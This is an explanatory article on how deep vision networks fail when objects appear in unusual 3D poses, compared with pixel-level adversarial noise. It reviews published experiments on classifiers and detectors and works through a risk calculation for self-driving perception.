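# Robustness of Deep Networks to Real-World 3D Object Variation in Safety-Critical Perception

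## What is 3D object variation, and how does it differ from digital noise?

A self-driving car, a warehouse robot or a drone has to identify the objects around it and determine where they are and how they are moving. The sensors and software that do this make up its perception system. Cameras are the most common sensors. Many vehicles add lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Deep neural networks now do most of the image interpretation. Engineers train such a network on large numbers of labelled examples until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing rules for it.

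3D object variation is a change in the physical scene before the camera takes the picture, such as a bus turning, a chair falling over or the camera moving closer. Digital noise is a change to the pixel values of an existing picture. Either can make a network fail on an object it recognised a moment earlier, but they differ in most other ways, including how we measure their size.

### What the networks output

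A classifier takes a whole image and gives it one label from a fixed list. The usual list comes from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. For each image the classifier computes 1,000 numbers that add up to 1, one for each label. Its answer is the label with the largest number, which is called the confidence score. The score need not match the chance that the answer is right. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, a classifier from Google, on computer-drawn pictures of a fire truck. It labeled an ordinary pose "fire truck" with a score of 0.99, but labeled two strange poses of the same truck "school bus" and "fireboat", each with a score of 0.98. The score is still somewhat informative, since across all the poses tested it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (typical values were 0.41 and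 0.21).

A detector draws a box around each object in a scene and gives each box a label and a confidence score. The software then discards boxes that score below a threshold, which Alcorn and colleagues set at 0.5 when they tested YOLOv3, a detector with 80 categories. So unlike a classifier, a detector can fail by returning nothing. A car can still steer around an object that is mislabeled but correctly located, but it can't steer around one the detector misses unless another sensor reports it.

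### Pose and its six numbers

An object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera. Three distances give the position (sideways, vertical and depth), and three angles give the orientation (yaw, pitch and roll). A bus changes its yaw when it turns a corner, its pitch when it drives up a ramp and its roll when it tips onto its side.

In computer graphics an object is a mesh of small triangles; the school bus that Alcorn and colleagues used had 6,244 of them. To put the bus in a new pose, the software takes each corner point v of each triangle, multiplies it by one rotation matrix per angle and adds a shift T:

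v′ = R_yaw · R_pitch · R_roll · v + T

Every point obeys the same rule, so the bus keeps its shape and size, but its picture changes because a camera records only the surfaces that face it. If the bus turns a quarter of the way round from a front view, the windscreen and headlights disappear and a long row of side windows comes into sight. If it tips over, the picture may show mostly roof or mostly axles. Sometimes a turn hides the one part that identifies the object. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, found that the best of their 38 networks mistook a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark when the pose hid the shape of its head, and they thought a person would have made the same mistake.

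Blur and changes of colour or texture alter small neighbourhoods of the image but leave its overall layout intact. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) distinguish these local distortions from changes to the image's global structure. An object's usual pose is the orientation in which it mostly appears in photographs. Some objects don't have one, so the study left out balls, which look alike from every side, and pens, which have no right way up. Recent general-purpose vision networks are still sensitive to the angle of view, and *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that performance fell most steeply at the first shifts away from the reference view.

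Studies differ slightly in which six numbers they use. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, use the object's scale instead of its distance and limit all six numbers to a range in which people can still recognise the object.

### Moving the object, the camera or the picture

Walking around a parked bus gives much the same views as standing still while the bus turns on the spot, because only the relative pose of the bus and camera determines which surfaces face the camera. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore describe a viewpoint by three rotations and three translations of the camera. They define viewpoint invariance as giving the same answer for any two views of one object. Even when the views of the bus match, moving the camera changes the street behind it but not which side is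 sunlit, while turning the bus does the reverse.

Rotating a camera about its optical centre, without moving it, is a much milder change. *Can Single-View Mesh Reconstruction Generalize to Robot Camera Rotation?* (2026) notes that this rotation reveals no new surfaces and causes no parallax, the apparent shift of near objects against far ones. The object appears elsewhere in the frame and somewhat stretched, but the camera would have to change position to show its other side.

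Rotating the flat picture is different again. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, write this operation with three numbers, an angle θ and two shifts, which send the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

This transformation moves the colours in an image without changing them. It can turn a photograph of a bus upside down, but no choice of the three numbers will produce the roof if the photograph does not show it. Because of perspective, even moving a real object sideways is not quite the same as sliding its picture sideways.

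Abbas and Deny tested three kinds of rotation separately. They rotated the whole image, including the background; they rotated the object within the image plane while the background stayed upright; and they rotated the object out of that plane, exposing new surfaces. Out-of-plane rotation was the hardest for most of their networks, though only slightly harder than rotating the object within the plane.

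Changes in light and background also count as 3D variation in the wide sense, because both are part of the physical scene. Experimenters usually fix them or vary them separately so they can tell which change caused an error. Alcorn and colleagues drew their objects on a plain background because a classifier can sometimes guess the label from the background alone, and they repeated their main test under bright, medium and dark light. *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) describes light with its own set of numbers. The camera takes ten numbers, three each for its position, the point it aims at and the upward direction, and one for the width of its view. Each lamp takes eleven, for position, aim, colour and size. A scene with four lamps therefore needs 54 numbers, none of which describes the object's shape.

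### The two formulas

| | Digital noise | 3D variation |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | x′ = x + d, with every entry of d between −e and e | x′ = R(w) |
| What changes | the pixel values of a finished image | the pose, before there is an image |
| Numbers one can vary | one for every pixel value | six |
| Limit on the change | the budget e | the range allowed for w |

On the left, x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and d is a list of the same length. A randomly chosen d is random noise, while a d computed to cause an error is a pixel attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made the set of allowed changes around each image an explicit part of the problem, and the budget e is the most common way to define that set. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant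 classifiers, uses a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Computers usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps. The budget is small so that the correct label stays the same, but an attacker still has many values to adjust. A CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels square with three colours, has 3,072.

On the right, R is the camera or, in a simulation, the renderer, the software that turns a 3D model, a pose, a light and a camera into an image. The symbol w stands for the six pose numbers. The original image x does not appear in this formula because a new pose produces a new image rather than an edit of the old one.

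One can of course subtract the old picture from the new one and call the difference d. A single row of eight pixels is enough to see why this does not bring 3D variation under the left-hand formula. A white object stands in front of a black wall, with its left edge in the middle of the row, and then moves two pixels to the right:

```
before       0   0   0   0   1   1   1   1
after        0   0   0   0   0   0   1   1
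difference   0   0   0   0  -1  -1   0   0
```

Two pixels have changed by 1, the full range. Each change is about 32 times the budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and about 64 times the ImageNet budget, but a person sees the same object, slightly further to the right. This is the mildest kind of 3D variation, a small sideways move in which no surface appears or disappears.

Euclidean distance, which RobustBench also uses to rank classifiers, has the same problem. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. If the edge runs the full height of such an image, the two-pixel move changes 64 pixels by 1 in each colour, which gives a distance of 8 even if only one colour is counted. Engstrom and colleagues note that a small shift or rotation usually looks harmless to people but is a large change in pixels. A small change in pixel distance can also greatly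 change what a person sees, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of erasing a few important edges. Because the moved object is outside the budget, a network can withstand every d within the budget without being tested on it. Engstrom and colleagues also found that resistance to pixel attacks did not bring resistance to shifts and rotations.

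### Average-case accuracy, worst-case accuracy and unfamiliar data

Average-case accuracy is the share of correct answers over poses drawn at random from a stated range. Worst-case accuracy is the share of correct answers when each object appears in the most damaging pose found in that range. Suppose a tester photographs each of 100 objects in the same 100 poses. Average-case accuracy is then the share of the 10,000 pictures that the network gets right, and worst-case accuracy is the share of objects that it gets right in all 100 poses. A network that fails on exactly one pose of every object scores 99% on average and 0% in the worst case.

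Random and worst-case accuracy can differ by nearly this much in real experiments. Engstrom and colleagues rotated images of handwritten digits by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. A standard classifier got 94% right when the rotations and shifts were chosen at random, but only 26% when they tried all 775 combinations on a grid and kept the most damaging one for each digit.

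A low worst-case score therefore does not imply a low average. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) explain why in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*. If 99% of the small changes around one image are harmless, but only 1% of those around another are, a worst-case test marks both as failures, even though a random change will rarely cause an error on the first image and almost always will on the second. They study noise, but the same arithmetic applies to poses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a measure between the worst case and the average, which tolerates a small proportion of failures around each image.

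A low average accuracy guarantees a low worst-case accuracy only when both are measured over the same objects and poses, where the worst case can never exceed the average. A network may do badly on average over every possible orientation and still make no mistakes within ten degrees of upright. Alcorn and colleagues sampled each angle uniformly from the full circle, so a bus on its roof counted as much as a bus on its wheels. Traffic has a very different mix of poses, so their average does not estimate how often a car's perception system would misclassify a bus. Worst-case scores can also mislead, because if the search misses the most damaging pose, the network looks safer than it is.

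Neither score alone shows whether a pose was out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data. An overturned bus is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on upright ones. Alcorn and colleagues distinguish this from an object whose category the network never learned. Declining to answer may be the best response to an unknown category, but the overturned bus still has a correct label among the categories the network learned.

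Not all worst-case failures come from such unfamiliar poses. Madan and colleagues drew camera and light settings evenly from a known range, trained classifiers on about half a million pictures made with those settings, then searched for errors inside the same range and found many. Slight changes in camera position often turned a right answer into a wrong one. They saw the same thing in a simpler test with two groups of random points instead of pictures. Networks that classified more than 99% of new points correctly still had an error close to nearly every correctly classified point, until the training set became very large.

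Madan and colleagues used rendered images because nobody can state exactly which poses a collection of internet photographs contains. When a network is trained on such a collection, researchers usually infer which poses are "out-of-distribution" from how people tend to take photographs. An unusual pose does not always cause a failure. The network that did poorly on the hammerhead shark recognised a forklift very well in all orientations.

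## Why is it considered a more serious failure than digital noise?

Many researchers think 3D variation endangers people more than digital noise does. Their case rests on six premises, and critics have objected to each. Not everyone agrees with the ranking. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, review a decade of work on pixel attacks and conclude that changes too small for people to see pose a huge risk to automated driving. Most of the experiments behind the debate date from 2017 to 2020 and used networks that engineers have since replaced, though newer tests address some of the same questions.

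### It requires no access to the computer

To add digital noise in the strict sense, an attacker has to break into the machine's computer or cables and change the image after the camera takes it and before the network reads it. Turning an object over doesn't require that access.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, applied this reasoning to the stop sign, a favourite example in papers on pixel attacks. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over works in any light and from any angle, and takes no knowledge of machine learning. They also looked for a real product or service that an attacker could only defeat with a change nobody would notice, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for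 instance, get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the visible changes.

The main objection is that pixel attacks can be used in the physical world. An attacker can compute a pattern, print it and stick it on an object, where any passing camera will record it. In 2017, several groups disagreed about whether such patterns would still work as a car's distance and viewing angle changed.

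Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, found that adversarially altered stop signs mostly did not fool detectors in physical tests. They printed altered pictures of stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At the shorter distance, a YOLO detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of the signs altered with one of their three methods. At the longer distance, it found 28% and 27%, so the alteration made almost no difference. They then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run, it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others.

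One weakness of the experiment was that the detector found only 30% of the signs in the unaltered photographs, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection further. Distance also did not weaken every pattern. One pattern, which the team computed against a classifier and then tested on the YOLO detector, did more damage from 1.5 metres than from 0.5 metres. The detector found 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the clean ones from 1.5 metres, compared with 47% and 67% from 0.5 metres.

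Two groups responded with patterns designed to survive a change of view. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with altered colouring and photographed it 100 times from many sides. Inception-v3 labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball, also altered, "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs and identified it correctly in 10. It recognised the unaltered prints every time. Both groups had full access to the networks they attacked,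 which an outside attacker would not have, although Eykholt and colleagues thought an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a vehicle's network.

The dispute then moved to detectors. Eykholt and colleagues had given their classifier small pictures cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in a street scene. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two common detectors on the same images and videos. Both found the stickered signs about as well as real ones. A detector seldom draws its box exactly around an object, and the group suspected that the resulting shifts disrupt the adversarial pattern. Two months later Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, made physical objects that fooled both detectors, although the alterations had to be large.

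Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, returned to the question with a newer type of classifier, a vision transformer. They stuck printed patches on seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each on average. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 45.26% of the photographs, but the rate depended heavily on the position of the camera:

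| Distance | Less than 15° off the original view | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| Over 3 m | 24.70% | 20.24% | no figure |

Lu and colleagues were right that the view matters a great deal, but their hope that changing it would make printed patterns harmless was mistaken. The patches almost never worked from close up at a steep angle, but at one to three metres a steep angle gave their highest success rate. Yuan and Zhang tested camera-only networks, so their figures do not show how often a car with lidar and radar would go wrong.

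Printed patterns weaken the first premise considerably because they also reach the network through the camera. But someone still needs the skill to compute them and a reason to put them up.

### It occurs without an attacker

Signs blow over in the wind, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Alcorn and colleagues mention, as a possible case of an unfamiliar view, a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white truck against a bright sky. Engstrom and colleagues showed that even modest random changes to an image can cause many errors. When they rotated CIFAR-10 images by random angles of up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. On ImageNet it fell from 76% to 63%. When they tried ten random transformations of each image and kept the most damaging,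 accuracy was 20% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet.

However, some digital noise also occurs naturally. Sensors have faulty pixels and produce random noise in poor light, and software discards detail when it compresses a video. Noise of this kind may affect far more frames than unusual poses do. The usual reply is that it has no aim, so it seldom hits on the precise change that would fool a network. That is true, but a falling sign has no aim either, and random poses do less damage than the worst ones. A fair comparison has to keep accidents and attacks apart:

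| | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Digital noise | sensor faults, compression | pixel attack |
| 3D variation | a sign that the wind blows over | a sign that someone knocks over |

Engstrom and colleagues, for example, contrast contrived pixel changes (top right of this table) with rotations that arise in ordinary use (bottom left). The contrast shows that 3D variation can be a problem even when nobody intends harm, but not that accidental 3D variation causes more errors than accidental noise.

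Another objection is that a car could drive for years without encountering most of the poses in laboratory tests such as Alcorn's. For example, it does not matter in traffic if a network fails on a bus seen from directly below. The Engstrom experiment partly addresses this objection because it used modest rotations, but it rotated flat pictures. How often a machine encounters a view that its network cannot handle depends on where the machine operates.

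### It can persist from frame to frame

A driving system receives many images of the same object. Lu and colleagues argued in their first paper that a majority vote over recent frames would protect a car from an altered sign, because the alteration works only from certain distances and the car soon moves past them. A vote gives less protection when the cause of the error persists from frame to frame, as it does when a lorry is lying on its side.

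Suppose a network misses an object in 30% of frames. If the misses are independent, a majority vote over 21 frames is wrong about 2.6% of the time. But if the object's pose alone determines whether the network misses it, the network misses it in all 21 frames or in none, and the vote is wrong 30% of the time, which is no better than using a single frame.

Real errors fall somewhere between these extremes. As a car approaches an object, the distance and often the viewing angle change, which may change the network's answer. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses two collections of video frames in which neighbouring frames look alike to people but classifiers give inconsistent answers. A vote could remove many of these errors. The overturned lorry suits the premise better than most examples, because driving straight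 towards it changes its apparent size much more than its orientation.

Deliberate attacks can also cause errors that persist across frames, as pose can. Eykholt and colleagues used stickers that fooled the classifier in 84.8% of frames, enough to win a majority vote. Lu and colleagues found that their detector's ordinary mistakes varied rather randomly between photographs of the same setting, while mistakes caused by altered patterns were consistent. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects across frames makes a car's detector harder to attack, but that carefully made attacks still succeed reliably. An intruder who controls the computer could alter every frame. The premise holds for random noise, which differs from one frame to the next, but is much weaker for deliberate attacks.

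### Defences against pixel attacks do not cover it

The experiments support this premise better than the others. The standard defence, adversarial training, adds pixel attacks to the training images so that the network learns to give the right label despite them. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether it also helps when someone rotates and shifts the picture:

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Training against pixel attacks |
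|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original images | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotation and shift | 60.93% | 58.33% |
| CIFAR-10, most damaging rotation and shift | 2.80% | 6.02% |
| Handwritten digits, original images | 99.31% | 98.65% |
| Handwritten digits, random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 88.02% |
| Handwritten digits, most damaging rotation and shift | 26.02% | 1.20% |

On CIFAR-10, the defence raised worst-case accuracy by three points but lowered accuracy on the original images by twelve. On the digits, it greatly reduced worst-case accuracy. When the team combined pixel attacks with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses, which suggests that the two kinds of attack exploit separate weaknesses. The team did not test this defence on ImageNet, and their rotations did not expose new surfaces of the objects.

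*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) extends the comparison to real changes of viewpoint, with a test of 40 ImageNet classifiers on 100,000 rendered images of 1,000 objects, each from a viewpoint chosen to cause errors. Networks trained against pixel attacks did poorly, as did those trained to withstand blur and similar damage. The best of the 40, a large network without such defences, reached 29.37% accuracy. Ruan and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, and found that they did better than traditional classifiers on ordinary views but also lost noticeable accuracy on the damaging ones.

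Taori and colleagues asked the question more broadly, with 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions. They first had to separate robustness from general skill. Suppose one network falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second still has the higher score, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. They therefore defined the effective robustness of a network f as

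ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the network's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new photographs, and β is the accuracy on the new photographs expected of an ordinary network with the same acc₁. A positive ρ means the network does better on the new photographs than expected from its accuracy on the standard test.

Networks' robustness to artificial changes had little or no correlation with their ρ on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24 for changes such as blur, noise and simulated weather, and −0.05 for pixel attacks. ImageNetV2 does not isolate pose, so this is evidence about natural variation in general. The results were similar on the other natural test sets, including ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

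The video frames were an exception. Networks trained against pixel attacks had an average ρ of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other, so the training made them steadier under small natural changes. But it also lowered their general accuracy. ResNet-50 networks, a common design, scored on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on the most difficult frames with the defence than without it, so on these tests a car would have been better off with the undefended network.

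More recent evidence is less direct but agrees. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) cites a finding that adversarial training can reduce robustness on some out-of-distribution data. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) treats protection against new types of attack as a separate problem, and its list of known types includes spatial changes, colour shifts, compression and weather. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that even models pre-trained on very large datasets, which did well on controlled test sets, were often less effective on real-world ones.

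If the two weaknesses are separate, a network that handles every pose may still fall to a pixel attack, so the separation alone doesn't show which failure is worse. The practical reason to treat failures on real-world variation as more serious is that defence research has concentrated on pixel attacks. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that all assumed roughly the same attacker, one who makes a small pixel change to a given image. An engineer who installs the best-studied defence therefore reduces the risk from pixel attacks but leaves the risk from natural changes about where it was. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that training needs to include a broader class of these natural changes.

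### Different networks fail on the same views

Engineers often add a second component in case the first fails, but this helps little if both networks fail on the same views. Alcorn and colleagues found that nearly all the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other classifiers, and about three quarters fooled the YOLOv3 detector.

Those figures are less alarming than they sound, because Inception-v3 misclassified about 97% of all the sampled poses. A second classifier that independently failed on 97% of poses would share about 97% of Inception-v3's failures by chance. Showing a common weakness requires networks that are right most of the time but still fail on the same poses.

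Networks seem to share trouble with unfamiliar views, though not to the same degree. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well vision-language models judge the progress of a task from images, and most did substantially worse when the camera view changed, especially the small and medium-sized models. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, the vision networks DINOv3 and CLIP held up comparatively well at extreme viewpoints, while SigLIP2 and TIPS deteriorated badly. *CNS-Bench* (2025) increases a change such as snow or a cartoon style in small steps and records where each classifier first fails. The failure points differed between classifiers and between types of change. Snow and cartoon styles are not poses, but the result is a reason not to assume that all networks fail at the same point. A backup network of a different kind may therefore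 catch some of the failures.

Pixel attacks also transfer between networks. Lu and colleagues noted in 2017 that an attacker can compute a change on one network and use it against another with a different design and training data. If so, the two kinds of failure differ less than Alcorn's figures suggest.

### People do not expect the error

A driver who can barely see through fog will not be surprised that the car's camera can't see through it. But in clear daylight, the driver can easily see an overturned bus and may assume that the car has detected it, and so react late.

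The premise is plausible but has little evidence. Gilmer and colleagues observe that learned functions can fail in counterintuitive ways, unlike the ways people or ordinary software have failed in the past, and that measuring errors on held-out data does not necessarily reveal these failures. They were writing about adversarial inputs generally, and they did not measure what drivers or engineers expect. An invisible change to the pixels is surely harder to anticipate than a strange pose. Engineers who know that a network is weak on overturned vehicles can test for this and warn the operators. Low confidence can also serve as a warning, but some wrong answers have very high confidence scores, as with the fire truck labelled "school bus".

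### A risk calculation

The premises matter for safety because they affect how many dangerous failures to expect. For N encounters with an object, that number is

F = N × p × m × s

where p is the share of encounters in which the condition occurs, m is the share of those in which the network misses the object, and s is the share of misses that no other safeguard catches.

All the numbers that follow are invented. A fleet of cars has 1,000,000 encounters with other vehicles. In 1 encounter out of 10,000 the other vehicle appears at an unusual view, which makes 100 encounters. The network misses 30% of these, or 30 vehicles. Another safeguard, such as lidar or an attentive driver, catches all but 10% of the misses, which leaves 3 dangerous failures. Other invented rates give a different order:

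| Condition | p | m | s | Dangerous failures per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual view | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Unusual view, on a route where such views are rare | 1 in 1,000,000 | 30% | 10% | 0.03 |
| Heavy sensor noise | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 1 |
| Printed pattern that one car passes | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Printed pattern that 20 cars pass | 1 in 50,000 | 80% | 50% | 8 |

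With these rates, attacks cause more failures than unusual views once they affect more than 7.5 encounters per million. A single pattern on a busy road could reach that level. Which causes more failures therefore depends largely on how many people want to attack cars and how long their patterns stay up, which experiments on images cannot measure.

The formula counts failures but doesn't weigh them by how much harm they do. An attacker can choose where and when to cause a failure, such as at a crossing outside a school at the end of the day, whereas a sign can fall over at any time. If a failure under attack does ten times as much harm as an accidental one, even the pattern that a single car passes counts as 4, compared with 3 for unusual views. This potential for greater harm is the strongest reason to keep worrying about deliberate attacks, however rare they are.

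The value of s is easy to get wrong. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a self-driving car must cope with junctions where the stop sign is missing, so failing to detect a sign need not cause a crash. But a safeguard that catches 90% of misses overall may catch far fewer at unusual views, especially if it is a second camera network with similar training. If it catches only half of the misses at those views, the number of dangerous failures rises from 3 to 15.

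## How much accuracy do image classifiers lose when familiar objects are turned?

The risk calculation needs a value for m, the share of unusual views on which a network fails. Most of the figures people quote come from three studies done between 2018 and 2022, which found accuracy losses of about 80, 40 to 45 and 30 percentage points. The last study also tested real objects and found a loss of only about 5 points. The networks in these studies are now old, but Ollikka and colleagues later found that most newer models still did badly on unusual poses, with Gemini 1.5 as the exception. The old figures are still useful as a baseline, and comparing the studies gives a fair idea of which changes of view cause the losses.

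### Random poses of 30 objects

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept 30 that looked realistic and that Inception-v3 recognised with high confidence. Most were vehicles, and the rest were things found on streets, such as a traffic light, a park bench, an umbrella and a German shepherd.

The first test used ordinary views of upright objects. Each object was turned through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees at three distances from the camera, which gave 36 pictures per object. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs, so the rendered pictures were good enough for it to classify. Accuracy varied little across these distances, from 84% at the two shorter ones to 81% at the longest.

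The main test used random values from the full circle for all three rotation angles. The centre of the object was also placed at random within the camera's view, over a wide range of depths. Each object appeared in three million pictures, a million under each of three lights. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of the pictures correctly.

Accuracy varied widely between objects. The supplementary materials for *Strike (with) a Pose* report 0.29% for the jeep, 3.48% for the school bus, 20.49% for the motor scooter and 49.88% for the umbrella. The mean over all 30 objects is about 7%, more than twice the median, because a few easy objects raise it. The 83.23% accuracy on ordinary views is also a mean, so comparing the two means is fairer and gives a loss of 76 points, rather than the 80 given by the median.

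Even among errors with a confidence score of at least 0.7, the median object received 240 different wrong labels. Light mattered less than pose. For the median object, the largest difference in accuracy between any two lights was 2.29 points, which is small compared with the 76-point loss from changes in pose, though not compared with an accuracy of 3%.

Alcorn and colleagues also checked whether real objects cause the same errors. They collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered each object in the same pose. The classifier failed on 98.3% of the renders when the photograph looked unlike those in ImageNet, but got about 45% right when the photograph looked ordinary, so some of those photographs were misclassified for reasons other than pose. The team then filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles and found frames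 that the classifier got wrong. The films show that such failures happen with real objects, but they do not give a failure rate because the team extracted only the misclassified frames.

### How small a change is enough?

In a separate test, Alcorn and colleagues measured how far a recognised object has to move before its label changes. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. They then tried 100 random values for each of the six pose parameters, holding the other five fixed.

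| What changed | Share of new values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

These distances are medians. The typical recognised pose was misclassified after some pitch change of about 8 degrees, but many other changes of that size would have left the label unchanged, and half of the poses needed a larger one. The true distances may be shorter, because a hundred random angles lie 3.6 degrees apart on average, and the test could easily have missed a harmful angle closer to the starting pose.

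The starting poses came from the random test, so many were presumably odd poses that the classifier only just recognised. The result therefore doesn't show that a truck on a slope of eight degrees usually fools a classifier. Slight tilts seem to do little harm when an object starts in its usual pose. Abbas and Deny tipped or turned upright objects by up to 10 degrees, and ResNet-50 still labelled 93% of the pictures correctly. They had picked objects that this network recognised well, so 93% is too high for objects in general.

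### Do other networks fail on the same poses?

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 of the random poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9, and tested other networks on the pictures. The median error rate across objects was 99.9% for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and 99.4% for ResNet-50. As the previous section explained, most of this overlap in errors could arise by chance when networks fail on nearly every pose.

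The test with the YOLOv3 detector is more informative because it has a baseline. It used 13 objects that the detector recognised well in ordinary views:

| Poses | Correct labels from YOLOv3 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary views | 93.80% |
| Random poses that Inception-v3 got right with high confidence | 81.03% |
| Random poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence | 24.50% |

The detector tended to fail where the classifier failed, although it had a different design and was trained on different photographs. The last two rows differ by more than 56 points, whereas they would be about the same if the two networks failed independently. Overall, the detector failed on 75.5% of the poses that fooled the classifier, but this figure varied widely between objects. The detector recognised the school bus in only 4 of its 1,350 poses but the jeans in 943.

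When the networks were wrong, they usually gave different labels. Inception-v3 gave the same wrong label in 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's. A machine that ran two classifiers side by side would therefore often get conflicting labels for an object in an unusual pose, which could at least serve as a warning.

### Why a 97% failure rate overstates everyday risk

Nearly all real buses would be close to upright, but such poses were very rare in the random test. A random pose is close to upright only if pitch and roll are both near zero or both near 180 degrees, because tipping a bus over along both axes puts it back on its wheels, facing the other way. If "close" means within 10 degrees on each axis, about 1 random pose in 160 is close to upright.

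Many of the randomly posed objects were also far away. In the ordinary views, objects were 4, 6 or 8 units from the camera, while the random poses spread them evenly over 28 units of depth. An object at 28 units covers about a forty-ninth of the area it covers at 4. The correct answers were concentrated among the closer objects. A very close object can extend past the edges of the picture, because the rules required only its centre to be in view.

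The lack of background clues can't explain much of the loss, because the ordinary views had a plain background too.

Distance doesn't seem to explain most of the failures either. Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random test with five balls, which look much the same from every side. Inception-v3 failed on 4% to 5% of the pictures of three footballs. It failed on 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a table-tennis ball, but many of those errors were reasonable, such as "golf ball". If distance were the main problem, Inception-v3 should have failed often on the footballs too. The comparison is imperfect because a football's black and white pattern may be unusually easy to recognise from afar.

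Some poses give too little information for anyone to identify the object. Abbas and Deny give the example of a jeep seen from below, which could be almost any car. Alcorn and colleagues did not test people, and they thought that labeling an object correctly in an arbitrary pose was an ill-posed task.

Suppose that one view in 1,000 (an invented proportion) shows an object in a random pose and the rest are ordinary. The classifier's accuracy would then be 83.15% instead of 83.23%. The 97% error rate on random poses is therefore a poor guide to how often a car would go wrong in normal driving, and an average score from normal driving would barely reflect a near-total failure on unusual poses.

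Besides running the random test, the team searched for poses that produce a chosen wrong label. They also retrained a classifier on misclassified poses, but this helped little with objects outside its training set.

### Photographs taken to order

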